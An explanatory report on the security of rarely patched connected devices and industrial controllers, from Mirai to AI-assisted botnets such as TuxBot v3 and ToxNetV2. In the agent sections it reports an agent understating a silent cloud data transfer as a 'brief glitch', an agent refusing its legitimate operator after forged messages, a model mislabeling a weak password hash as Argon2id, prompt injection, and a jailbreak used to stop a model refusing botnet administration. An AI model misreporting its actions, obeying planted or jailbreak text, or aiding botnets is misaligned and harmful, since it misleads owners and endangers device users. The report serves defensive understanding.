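# Internet-connected devices that are rarely patched, and what AI agents change about their security

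## The devices, how they are reached and what an AI agent adds

An embedded device is a product with a small built-in computer that does one job. Examples include home routers, security cameras, television boxes, robot vacuums, printers and the controllers that run pumps in a waterworks. These devices run on firmware, which is software stored in their memory. Firmware normally changes only when the maker issues an update and the device or its owner installs it. Makers issue few updates for cheap products and stop altogether when a model reaches its end of life, but people keep using the devices with any remaining flaws unfixed.

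Criminals have exploited rarely patched devices since at least 2016, when the Mirai malware gathered cameras and routers into a botnet, a group of hijacked devices under one operator's control. AI agents are newer. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. It can dim the lamps for its owner, search unfamiliar firmware for flaws, or help an intruder work out what a controller does. How much agents change the security of these devices depends on what the devices are, who can send them messages, and what an agent adds that a person with an ordinary computer could not.

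Some of these devices are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes such as water treatment or power supply. OT includes programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that directly switch pumps, valves and motors. Like a cheap camera, a PLC often has old firmware and no one on site, but a wrong command to a PLC at a water plant can lead to a boil-water notice.

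### How many there are

Analysts call connected devices the "Internet of Things", or IoT, and their recent estimates of the number of devices are close. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that there were 21 billion active devices at the end of 2025. The firm estimates the number for more than 250 kinds of use, country by country, and adds them together. IoT Analytics (2026), a competitor, estimated 21.1 billion for the same date. *IoT connections outlook*, from the Swedish mobile network equipment maker Ericsson, gives 22.3 billion.

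These figures come from market models and depend heavily on what the modellers leave out. IoT Analytics' *Connected IoT device market update* (2024) counts connected PLCs but excludes computers, phones, tablets and simple one-way tags. Where a controller or gateway collects readings from wired sensors, the report counts only the controller or gateway, which has an average of 33 such sensors behind it. The firm estimated that there were 23.4 billion of these uncounted sensors in 2023. Including them would have raised that year's official total from 16.6 billion to about 40 billion.

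Almost 60% of the devices in the Transforma count are consumer products, and about four in five connect over short-range radio such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or Zigbee, which Ericsson (2025) defines as typically reaching up to 100 metres. Buyers received about 5 billion new devices in 2025. These figures count a Bluetooth thermometer the same as a water utility's pump controller, and they don't measure how many devices run old firmware or would accept a command from a stranger.

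### Why they differ from phones and laptops

A handful of companies write the software for nearly all phones and laptops, and they release fixes every few weeks. Phones can show update reminders on their screens, and IT departments manage office laptops. Most embedded devices have neither a screen for reminders nor an IT department to manage them. They form a long tail of many different models, each sold in modest numbers and each getting little security work.

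The long tail of devices consists of many models from relatively few manufacturers. *All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) analysed user-run scans of home networks, covering 83 million devices in 16 million households. The popular types and brands varied dramatically from region to region, but 100 manufacturers had produced more than 90% of the devices, as Security Boulevard (2019) reported from the same research. If that still holds, a few dozen companies could improve security a great deal by changing their practices.

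Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, described cheap, unofficial Android television boxes that sell for $40 to $400 under many obscure brand names and model numbers. Inside, they share a handful of circuit boards with no discernible security built in. A flaw in one board therefore appears in boxes sold under many names, and an owner can't tell from the label whether a box is affected.

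Makers seldom support a connected device for as long as people expect to use it, which makes matters worse. Users expect roughly a decade, according to research cited in *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work cited in the same paper found more than 2 million end-of-life devices still in use, nearly 300,000 of them running five years after the maker had abandoned the matching phone app. Kang and colleagues used a classifier to collect 61,500 Android companion apps that had either left the app store or gone two years without an update. They checked a sample by hand and found that a third were not companions to any device, which would put the real number nearer 40,000. Because people control most consumer devices through a phone app, that still leaves many products with a main control panel that nobody maintains.

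Because these devices have no administrator, a household usually won't notice that its television box has joined a botnet. Krebs on Security judged that most internet users, and probably many security experts, lack the skills to monitor their own network traffic.

### Four routes to a device

An attacker can use a flaw in a device only if they can send the device a message. Reachability means whether a given party can do so. The four common routes are an open internet address, the maker's cloud service, the local network, and a hub or assistant. One device may have several of them.

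Anyone can send messages to a device with an open address on the public internet. Companies scan for such devices continuously and sell or publish what they find. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 machines running industrial control services on the open internet in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024, with more than 40,000 of them in the United States. Roughly 70% are on consumer and mobile networks, because a pump house or a remote well often has no connection other than a cellular modem. The public registration record for the modem's address names the mobile carrier. A researcher who spots the exposed controller can warn the carrier, but the carrier has no authority over the machine, and the utility may never hear of the problem.

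These counts are rough. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* found 68,243 internet-facing OT devices, about half the Censys number, in a 2025 search that used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and a particular set of industrial protocols. Shodan had labeled some of them as decoys, which researchers set up to attract attackers. In August, Censys (2026) reviewed its own data and removed machines that were probably not real industrial devices. The evidence supports little more precision than "on the order of a hundred thousand." Such scans also miss most devices, because they detect only those that face the internet and, as USENIX, the computing research association, points out, overlook those on private home networks.

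Most consumer products use the maker's cloud service instead. The camera or vacuum cleaner opens an outward connection to the maker's server and keeps it open, and the server relays commands from the owner's phone. This is why a person can check the front door from another country without changing the router's settings. It also means that one company's servers can send commands to every unit it has sold, so a mistake in how those servers check permissions affects every unit at once, even if the devices themselves are secure. In Rapid7's *Beyond the Device* (2026), a security researcher who had attended the CES electronics fair described trust that used to be local moving into central systems that can affect every device connected to them. This is an impression from the fair rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with how these products are designed.

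The cloud route also stays open after the company closes. Every app that Kang and colleagues examined contained at least one internet domain that no longer answered, had changed hands or was on a blocklist. Anyone who registers a lapsed domain may receive the data that apps still send to it, which for a smart-home product can include whether the door is locked. The researchers describe this as something the design allows, and do not report any cases of it happening.

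Many people think of the local network, the part behind the router, as safe. A home router using IPv4, the older internet addressing system, shares one public address among all the devices in the house. When a message arrives that no device requested, the router drops it because it cannot determine which device should receive it. This protection is a side effect of the shortage of IPv4 addresses. The newer system, IPv6, has enough addresses for every device to have its own, even light bulbs.

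Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025), in *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, measured how many home devices can be reached over IPv6, which doesn't need the address sharing that accidentally shields devices under IPv4. They received answers from 93.8 million IPv6 addresses, of which 14.9 million belonged to devices inside home networks in 144 countries rather than to the routers. They reached eleven times as many HP printers as Shodan finds on the IPv4 internet, as well as thousands of iPhones and smart lights that address sharing would have kept out of reach by default. A device that answers isn't necessarily vulnerable, a single device can hold several addresses, and some of the "homes" are small offices. A router can still block unrequested messages under IPv6 if its maker builds in a firewall and switches it on, but the millions of answers mean that many routers don't block them.

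Attackers can also reach devices from inside the home network, and no router setting would stop them. The television boxes that Krebs on Security described accept commands without a password from anything on the same network. Operators of one botnet reached them through apps that quietly rent out a household's internet connection to strangers, and such an app can arrive on a guest's phone. The botnet had more than 2 million devices by January 2026.

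The last route is through a hub or assistant. A hub is a box or program in the home that connects to many devices and lets the owner control them from one place. The voice assistant in a smart speaker does the same job. Many Zigbee and Bluetooth devices have no internet address and rely on a hub for any contact with the outside. Anyone who controls the hub can therefore control the devices connected to it, including those that would otherwise be unreachable.

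### MQTT and the Model Context Protocol

Many devices and hubs exchange messages over MQTT, a messaging system widely used for sensor readings. A thermometer, for example, publishes its reading under a named topic to a central program called the broker, which passes it to every program subscribed to that topic. Whoever sets up MQTT has to arrange any check on who really sent a message.

People who set up MQTT brokers, the servers that relay messages between devices, often don't require a password. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems*, a paper on computerised greenhouses, cites internet scans that found more than 102,000 brokers open to anyone without a password. Some of these may carry nothing more sensitive than greenhouse temperatures, but the risk is greater when a broker also carries commands to devices.

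The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. A small program called an MCP server offers a service's functions to the model with a description of each, and the model calls the ones it needs. Developers therefore don't have to write a separate connection for each pair of model and service.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Olvera (2025) describes how a protocol meant to let a desktop app open local files became a common way to connect models to other software within a year, with OpenAI adopting it and Microsoft building it into Windows. Hundreds of MCP servers now connect models to outside services, including smart-home devices. A proper system for checking who is making a request was added after the protocol's release, and many servers had yet to adopt it in September 2025. One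 of the volunteers who maintain MCP's software told Olvera that a delay of weeks or months was quick by the standards of internet protocols. That is fair, but the devices these servers connect to will be in place for ten years.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) combined these parts in a working system, described in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*. Three agents, each using a different commercial language model, ran on a desktop computer, a mini-PC and an Android phone. They coordinated over MQTT and controlled five lights, three switches, a camera and some sensors through Home Assistant, a popular hub program that also has an MCP link. On average, 117 milliseconds passed between an agent's command and a confirmed change in a light. A door lock takes about half a second to turn, so in principle another program, but not a person, could catch a bad command before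 the bolt moved.

The researchers then tested attacks on their own broker. They sent messages with no sender, messages under another agent's name, repeats of old messages, and messages directly to safety-critical topics. The broker accepted all of them. Sending them required valid broker credentials, and the test system was not open to the internet, so these results describe what an intruder could do after a first break-in. MQTT's weak checks were known long before AI agents, but a false message can now be an instruction to unlock a door.

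### Three roles an agent can play

News reports tend to describe quite different events as "AI hacking". In one kind, the agent is an authorised operator that acts for the owner, with the owner's credentials, on devices the owner has put under its control, as in the Zhan test system. The hazards are ordinary error and prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions planted in the text it reads and so uses its legitimate access to carry out an illegitimate order. A subtler failure occurred in the test system, where obviously forged messages led an agent to treat the whole channel as compromised and refuse its real operator's commands until a person confirmed them by another route.

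An attacker can also use an agent to find a device they have no right to access, understand how it works, or write software to attack it. The agent does not come with access to the device, and the intent is the attacker's. A fair assessment compares what the attacker can do with the agent to what the same person could do in the same time without it.

In the remaining role, the agent exceeds its instructions by taking a step that neither its owner nor an attacker asked for. Something similar but milder happened when Zhan and colleagues deliberately gave the agent on the phone more sensor data than its local model could take in. The agent's software switched to a cloud service outside the home and sent the data there without notifying the user, and the agent mentioned only a "brief glitch". This counts as overstepping only in a weak sense, because the switch was a built-in fallback and not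 the model's decision, but the owner had set up the system to keep such data at home.

Telling the roles apart afterwards can be difficult. Jason Keirstead, a security executive whom Olvera interviewed, says it is much harder to trace who was responsible for what when an account belongs to an agent whose actions vary with the situation than when it belongs to a bot that does the same thing every day. The broker tests add another problem, because a log that lists an agent as the sender of a command is weak evidence if any program with the password could have written that name.

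### What "widening the attack surface" could mean

An attack surface is the set of all points at which an unauthorised party could influence a system. The claim that AI agents widen it combines at least four separate claims: that they make more devices reachable, bring new power over physical things, supply knowledge, and lower the cost of attacks. A given incident may support only one of these. The first two enlarge the attack surface in the strict sense, while the other two let more people use more of it without changing its size.

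An AI agent makes more devices reachable in some cases but not in others. An owner who connects a hub to an assistant that also reads incoming email creates a new path from any stranger with an email address to the hall light. But if an intruder asks an agent about a controller that was already on the open internet, the intruder could have reached that controller without the agent.

Obscure devices have had some accidental protection because an attacker must first work out how an unfamiliar model communicates, and documentation is often poor or absent. An AI agent that can do this work removes that protection. But attackers don't always need such knowledge. The television boxes required no password, and 2 million devices were compromised without anyone needing to know much about them.

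If AI agents lower the cost of studying a device model, attacks on less common models can become profitable. Suppose that studying one model costs an attacker C and that each hijacked unit brings in v. The attack pays only if the number of reachable units is greater than C divided by v. To use invented numbers, if the study costs $10,000 and a unit is worth $1, the attacker needs more than 10,000 reachable units. If the study costs $100, the attacker needs more than 100. The difference matters because most models in the long tail have few units. A defender who wants to examine those models faces the same calculation and also benefits from a lower cost, but getting the fix installed is not as cheap.

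An AI agent that holds working credentials for a pump can act on the physical world. It can move water by itself, whether by mistake or through malice. If a model only explains the pump's control system to an intruder, the intruder still has to send the command. The harm an agent with credentials could do depends on which commands the pump accepts, whether a separate safety device overrides dangerous settings, and whether anyone has to approve the agent's commands.

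## Mirai and the botnets that followed it, 2016 to 2026

On 1 August 2016, a computer at an American hosting company spent about two hours scanning the internet for devices that offered a remote login. The Mirai malware appeared about forty minutes after the scan ended and infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs that morning and the next seven months from internet measurements, malware samples and the records of companies that Mirai attacked. The study is the natural baseline for comparing later botnets, including those that criminals have built with help from AI.

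### How Mirai spread

A device infected with Mirai sent connection requests to random internet addresses. When another device answered and offered a remote login, Mirai tried a few usernames and passwords from a built-in list of 62 pairs, many of them factory settings. If one worked, the infected device reported the login to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. The newly infected device then started scanning too.

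To count infections, the researchers used a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that they watched without answering. Mirai's traffic stood out because each scanning message carried its target's address in a field that ordinary software fills with a random number. The telescope received 116.2 billion of these messages from 55.4 million addresses. Internet providers keep giving home connections new addresses, so there were far fewer infected devices than addresses. The researchers therefore counted how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour.

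Mirai had infected about 64,500 devices after 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that it initially doubled every 75 minutes. That pace can't have lasted a day, because 11,000 devices would have become more than 600 million. Even the initial pace was slower than that of older worms such as Code Red, which attacked Windows servers in 2001 and doubled every 37 minutes, and Blaster, which doubled every nine. The researchers suggest that weak processors, unreliable password guessing or overloaded installation servers may have slowed Mirai. The botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

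The devices themselves were harder to identify. The researchers compared the infected addresses with scans by Censys and could identify less than a third of the responses, partly because Mirai shut down some of the services that would have revealed what a device was. Most of the responses they could identify came from security cameras, video recorders and home routers. The proportions depend on which service was scanned. Cameras and recorders made up 37% of responses to one kind of scan, and routers made up half of the responses to another. The most common makers included well-known brands such as Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco.

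Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infections. Colombia had 14% of infected devices but under 2% of the world's devices that offered the login service Mirai looked for. Most of its infected devices were on the network of one provider, Telefónica Colombia. By February 2017, infections on that network had fallen by 98.5%, a drop of more than 38,000 devices, which suggests that the provider had stepped in without waiting for the devices' owners to act.

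### Why so simple a program worked

Manufacturers had given every unit of a model the same username and password, and had often left the login reachable from the internet. Mirai could therefore get into every reachable unit with a single entry from its list of passwords. Many owners had no reason to know this login existed, because they controlled their cameras through an app or a web page, and changing the password there did not always change the hidden one.

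Mirai also needed a device only to make network connections, which every connected device can do, so its authors could compile nearly the same code for different processors and run it on products from dozens of makers. The variety of models in the long tail gave little protection, because Mirai's authors didn't study any of them in depth. They needed only a username and password to add a model to the list, so even one with a few hundred reachable units was worth including.

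Infected devices mostly kept working, so their owners had no reason to check them. Mirai stayed only in working memory, so restarting a camera removed it. But the password stayed the same, and another infected device could reinfect the camera within minutes.

Personal computers had a similar problem in the early 2000s, and their makers responded by closing unneeded network services by default and installing updates automatically. Antonakakis and colleagues argue that makers of connected devices had ignored both lessons. A student wrote much of Mirai, and none of it required more than a competent student's skill.

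### OVH, Krebs and Dyn

Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send traffic to a target at once until it can no longer serve real visitors. One of the first large targets, in mid-September 2016, was OVH, a French web hosting company. The study's co-author Bursztein writes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that OVH put the peak at one terabit per second from 145,000 devices. That is about 7 megabits per second per device, roughly what a household uses to stream a film. OVH did not share its data with the researchers, and its figure is well above anything they measured.

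An attack on 21 September hit Krebs on Security, the site of the journalist Brian Krebs. It peaked at 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on his site since 2012. Akamai, which had been protecting the site, withdrew its support, and Krebs had to move to a Google service for threatened publishers. There is good evidence that Mirai was responsible for this attack. In Akamai's sample of almost 13,000 attacking addresses, 96% matched devices that the telescope had recorded scanning.

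The best-known attack came a month later. Dyn ran part of the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, and when Mirai flooded its servers on 21 October, many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude from the logs that the attackers were probably after gaming companies and that the disruption to Dyn's other customers was incidental, although newspapers described an attack on the internet itself. The addresses under attack at Dyn all had links to Sony's PlayStation network, and the same operators were attacking Xbox and other game servers that day. Of the addresses that sent the attack traffic, 71% belonged to known Mirai devices, a smaller share than in the Krebs attack, so other machines may have joined in.

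DDoS attackers often bounce their traffic off badly configured third-party servers to multiply it. Only 2.8% of Mirai's attack commands used this method, compared with about three quarters of the attacks sold by commercial DDoS services at the time. Mirai's operators had enough devices to do without it.

### Copies, rivals and convictions

Mirai's author published its source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, three weeks before the Dyn attack. Anyone could then run a copy, and Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Over five months, the operators launched 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, including Minecraft servers, a Russian cooking blog and an Italian politician's website. This mix of targets is consistent with DDoS services selling attacks to anyone who paid.

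The operators also fought each other. Their malware removed competing programs and closed the login it had used to get in, and Mirai botnets attacked about a tenth of the operators' control servers. Vigilantes released Hajime to lock Mirai out of devices and BrickerBot to disable devices permanently.

Improving the code did not reliably get an operator more devices. One group kept adding passwords to its version of Mirai but ranked only 19th of the 33 by how often infected devices looked up its servers through one large American internet provider. The group that attacked Dyn had the most lookups, and the researchers found no sign that it had developed its version. This evidence is indirect and comes from one provider, but it is a reason for caution about claims that better malware, whether written by people or AI, means bigger botnets.

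One change to the code that did matter came in November 2016, when a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, added a way to exploit a flaw in the system that internet providers use to configure customers' routers remotely. His version knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. Kaye later told a German court that he had wanted to control the routers quietly, not stop them working. Mirai also spread through the same flaw elsewhere in Europe, which brought it to its peak of 600,000 infected devices. Deutsche Telekom could send its routers a fix automatically, and by 10 December the European networks were no longer among the most infected.

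Kaye received a suspended sentence of a year and a half in Germany. He also admitted taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet provider to attack its competitor Lonestar, which suffered 616 attacks, more than any other target. Mirai's authors, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2017 and avoided prison after helping investigators with other cases. A court later ordered Jha to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University, where he was a student. The prosecutions could not undo the release of Mirai's source code, which criminals have built on since.

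### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the way past the router

Researchers first noticed Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, in 2024. Kimwolf, the botnet of 2 million devices (mostly television boxes) mentioned earlier, is Aisuru's Android version, according to Synthient, a company that tracks botnets and proxy networks. CyberInsider reported that attacks by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, reached about 30 terabits per second. That is thirty times what OVH reported in 2016 and nearly fifty times the attack on Krebs.

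Mirai could infect only devices that accepted messages from the open internet, so it couldn't reach a camera behind an ordinary home router. Kimwolf's operators got past routers using residential proxy services, which sell customers the use of a home internet connection by sending their traffic through a phone or television box in somebody's house. Krebs on Security found that many such services run on phones through a component hidden in a game, a VPN or another app, often without the owner's meaningful consent.

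Many proxy services let customers send requests to other devices in the house whose connection they rent, whereas a careful service lets them reach only the internet. A criminal could rent a connection, search the home network from the inside for unprotected television boxes and infect them.

Synthient warned 11 large proxy providers on 17 December 2025, and told SecurityWeek that all of them were affected to some degree. One of the largest, IPIDEA, blocked the route later that month. This could not help everyone, because Synthient also found that many of the newly captured boxes already had the malware on them when they were sold. It advised owners of infected boxes to wipe or destroy them.

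The same weakness exists in workplaces. Infoblox, which monitors how networks look up internet names, found that nearly a quarter of its cloud customers had sent queries to domains that Kimwolf used. A query suggests that a proxy was running somewhere on the customer's network and that Kimwolf was probing through it, but it doesn't prove that Kimwolf infected anything there. The Infoblox researcher who wrote up the finding wondered what someone could do from inside a hospital's network.

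On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany took down the servers behind the four botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices. Tsvetkova (2026) reported in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* that the targets included US Defense Department websites. According to the US Department of Justice, some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars, and the attackers sometimes demanded payment to stop the attacks.

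Court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid and 25,000 to Kimwolf. These figures probably overstate the number of separate attacks, since operators often repeat a command or send it from several servers. Antonakakis and colleagues grouped 64,000 Mirai commands by target and time to get the 15,194 attacks mentioned above.

The takedown removed the command servers but did not change the devices. *Kimwolf v7*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since described a new version of the malware with an upgraded ability to flood targets with traffic.

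### From floods to rented connections

Kimwolf's operators made money from DDoS attacks, and Synthient also saw them selling proxy bandwidth and getting paid to install apps on the boxes. Antonakakis and colleagues had expected something like this in 2017, when they wrote that future malware might use routers for advertising fraud and storage devices for mining cryptocurrency.

Renting out a home connection can earn money every day without drawing attention, whereas a flood is noticed by its victim within seconds and earns money only while a customer is paying for it. Buyers want home connections because websites tend to trust visitors who appear to be ordinary families. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reported that IPIDEA's buyers included state-sponsored hackers as well as ordinary criminals. The household risks having its IP address turn up in the records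 of someone else's crime.

Google dismantled much of IPIDEA's proxy network, which ran on millions of consumer devices, and then acted against another network, NetNut. Google estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices, but warns that the size of such networks is extremely hard to judge, partly because they overlap. A proxy company that loses devices buys capacity from its competitors and resells it, so its customers may hardly notice the disruption. Google concluded that it would have to act against several connected companies at once.

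Proxy networks and botnets also feed each other. Kimwolf spread through rented connections, and the boxes it captured became connections to rent.

### x.cpe, a backdoor from the factory

In November 2026 Google announced that it had shut down a botnet that used a backdoor already in the devices' firmware, so the criminals did not need to break in. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes the backdoor, called x.cpe, which was in more than 1.3 million devices, mostly Android television boxes. Google has "high confidence" that the manufacturer, Videostrong of Shenzhen, put it there on purpose and sold access to criminals, who used the boxes for advertising fraud and as residential proxies.

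Videostrong made devices for other brands as well as its own. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, counted 1,472,554 infected devices across 206 models between June and October, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). Malaysia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan had the most. The backdoor also turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices. Google saw the operators taking live screenshots and copying account details from some devices.

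Google's announcement also mentions at least 10 million more devices that are not part of the botnet. They are controlled by the criminals who bought access from Videostrong and who also spread their malware by other routes. Google took down the criminals' control servers in the same operation and expects them to lose those devices as a result, but also to switch to new tools quickly.

Choosing a certified product would not have protected a buyer. Google tests Android devices before certifying them, but Videostrong passed by loading the malicious code only after a device had started up for the first time, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). Google has since changed its review process and banned the company from making certified devices. The backdoor received commands over MQTT, which many legitimate smart-home products also use.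 If an owner deleted the backdoor, the box reinstalled it from a protected part of its storage at the next restart.

Regular updates, the usual remedy for insecure devices, would not have helped either, because the company that wrote the updates was running the backdoor. The backdoor is still on the boxes, but Google and its partners used legal action to take over the domains that the boxes contact for instructions. The owners' protection now depends on keeping criminals from controlling those domains for as long as the boxes stay plugged in.

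The ways botnets got into devices changed very little over the decade. Mirai used passwords that makers had published or never varied, Kimwolf used boxes that asked for no password, and the x.cpe boxes were already compromised when they arrived. Botnet operators who wanted more ways in could use N-days, publicly known flaws that remain unpatched on some devices, and embedded devices have many of these. An AI model that finds new flaws would add to an already large supply. It might be more useful for the tedious work of building and running a botnet, which is what criminals first used it for.

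### TuxBot v3

In July 2026 Unit 42 described TuxBot v3 Evolution, a botnet kit that its developer had written with considerable help from a language model. The researchers had found the complete source code, so they could see in unusual detail what the developer and the model had each done. The developer had left the model's working notes in the files. While converting an existing attack script, for example, the model had written, "Wait, where is the command?" The developer had also left in a notice, which the model had added to the top of about 60 files, saying that the code was for education and authorised research only.

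The model wrote parts of the malware and of the server that controls it, and translated existing attack code into the kit's own format. Much of the rest came from an open-source DDoS tool, which the developer had copied in January 2025, and from Aisuru and other botnets. The developer also imported a ready-made list of 1,496 usernames and passwords, about 24 times as long as Mirai's. The kit could produce malware for 17 types of processor and included a control panel for selling attacks. Unit 42 thinks one person may have made the whole kit.

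Unit 42 estimated that about 70% of the kit worked. It could search for devices, guess passwords, survive a restart and flood a target. Nearly all of the code for exploiting known flaws failed. The developer had collected attacks on more than 30 families of devices, and the flaws in the examples Unit 42 lists had been public since 2020 or 2022. One set of these attacks was complete, but the program never ran it. Another set failed because the tool that packaged the attacks and the program meant to run them used different file formats. The control panel offered customers dozens of attack methods, but 47 of them produced the same basic flood.

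The model made one mistake that a developer skimming the file could easily miss. It was supposed to protect the operators' passwords with Argon2id, a modern method. The required software library was missing, so the model used a weaker method, but labelled the code as Argon2id and formatted the results to match.

Unit 42 blames most of the faults on the use of the model, but its own account makes the cause less clear. In one case, the developer changed an encryption key but forgot to update a separate tool that used the old one, so several features were left with unreadable data. Programmers were making this kind of mistake long before they used AI. The more general fault was that nobody had tested whether the parts worked together, although the developer had 254 automated tests of flooding speed.

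These bugs offer weak protection. Unit 42's researchers repaired several features with a few prompts to a language model. They knew what to look for, but the developer could learn that too. The speed tests in the archive date from January 2026, and coding models have improved considerably since then. The control server that Unit 42 found online in March didn't quite match the source code, and six new samples of the malware turned up in April, so the operator may already have a better version.

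Unit 42 gives no count of infected devices. A screenshot of the control panel shows one connected device, which looks like a test. There is no evidence that TuxBot came near the size of Mirai, let alone Kimwolf.

TuxBot also did little that older botnets could not. Its most effective way into devices was still a list of passwords. One of its more advanced features, generating new control addresses automatically, had been tried in a version of Mirai in 2016, and Unit 42 describes TuxBot's methods of hiding and surviving restarts as well established. TuxBot does give its operator more ways to stay in touch with infected devices than the usual copy of Mirai, and it encrypts the main one. The model mainly saved labour, letting a developer who seems not to have understood all of the code assemble a larger kit than they could probably have written alone. Nobody knows how long the same person would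 have taken without the model, so it is impossible to say how much time it saved.

### ToxNetV2

*ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026 by Joe Security, a company that makes malware analysis tools, describes a botnet of the same name whose developer connected a language model to it. The model acts as a kind of system administrator for the running botnet. ToxNetV2 targets Linux devices with 64-bit ARM processors, which are found in phones, television boxes and many newer embedded products. It is peer-to-peer, so infected devices can pass messages among themselves without all having to contact one central server.

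The operator's copy of the program, the controller, collects information about the botnet and the machine it runs on, such as memory and processor use. It sends this to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, through a service hosted by the chipmaker Nvidia. The instructions sent with it include a jailbreak, text meant to stop the model from refusing. When the model returns recommendations in a set format, the controller queues them as proposed actions.

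Some of these actions are minor, such as writing to a log, and the controller can carry out a few of them by itself. Others are serious and need the operator's approval: running commands, changing files, logging in to other computers and compiling new software. Approval runs everything in the queue at once, so an operator used to sensible suggestions about disk space could easily approve a bad one along with them.

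The infected devices contain no working AI. They search for new victims and flood targets with conventional code, much as Mirai's did, so ToxNetV2 is not a self-spreading AI worm. The model monitors the operator's memory use but provides no special way into a device, so it does not make a router easier to infect if the router has a strong password and no remote login open to the internet.

Joe Security worked out how ToxNetV2 functions by analysing the program. The analysis shows what the model can trigger, but little about whether its advice is good or what mistakes it has made in use. Finding out how many devices the botnet has infected would take network measurements like those Antonakakis and colleagues made for Mirai.

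Earlier successors to Mirai had no AI model that could read the state of a botnet and draft the next command, so ToxNetV2 is new in that narrow sense. The model probably gives its operator only a modest benefit, because botnets had already grown to millions of devices without one, and their operators' troubles came mostly from rivals and the police. The operator also now depends on Nvidia for recommendations. If Nvidia closed the operator's account, the recommendations would stop until the operator found another model, but the infected devices would keep scanning and flooding.

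## Attacks on industrial controllers without AI

People who attack industrial controllers target the machinery, whereas botnet operators want a device's internet connection and seldom care what else the device does. The program in a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads sensors, such as a gauge in a water tank, and switches pumps or valves in response. Plant operators follow the process on a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI). Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system that shuts everything down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. An intruder can change the program, falsify what the screen shows or tamper with the safety system. Attackers had done all three by 2017, years before AI agents could have helped them.

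### Stuxnet, the Ukrainian power cuts and Triton

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malware written for a single plant, Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. It looked for the Siemens controllers that ran the plant's gas centrifuges and made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Natanz's control network had no internet connection, so Stuxnet spread on USB drives and used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not fixed. It reached around 100,000 computers worldwide but damaged no machinery elsewhere, because it was programmed to act only on the arrangement of equipment at Natanz.

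Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. According to the New York Times, the two countries first tested it on the same type of centrifuge that Iran used, which few other attackers could have obtained. But Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke and kept enriching uranium.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors in Ukraine. After months inside the companies' office networks, they took over control-room computers and opened circuit breakers with the operators' own software. They also corrupted the firmware of devices that connected the control rooms to the substations. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies lacked full remote control for weeks.

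A year later, an attack on one transmission substation outside Kyiv left part of the city without power for about an hour. This time the malware, Industroyer, could send commands to the breakers by itself. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring the power might damage the grid, but had failed because of their own mistakes. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included both power cuts.

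In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with Triton, malware they had written to reprogram the plant's Schneider Electric safety controllers. In August the controllers went into a fault state, probably because of an error in the attackers' code, and shut the plant down as they were designed to do. Investigators then found the malware. Nobody was hurt. A physical switch on the controllers would have blocked the changes, but someone had left it in the position that allows reprogramming. The US Treasury later sanctioned a Russian government research institute for its part in the attack.

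None of these attackers started from a controller open to the internet. They spent months or years reaching the equipment, and both Industroyer and Triton still seem to have failed at the most dangerous step.

### The Unitronics controllers, 2023

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began taking over PLCs made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. These controllers were on the open internet, and many still had the factory password or none. The attackers replaced the normal display with an anti-Israel message. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US agencies, reports at least 75 compromised devices and links the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

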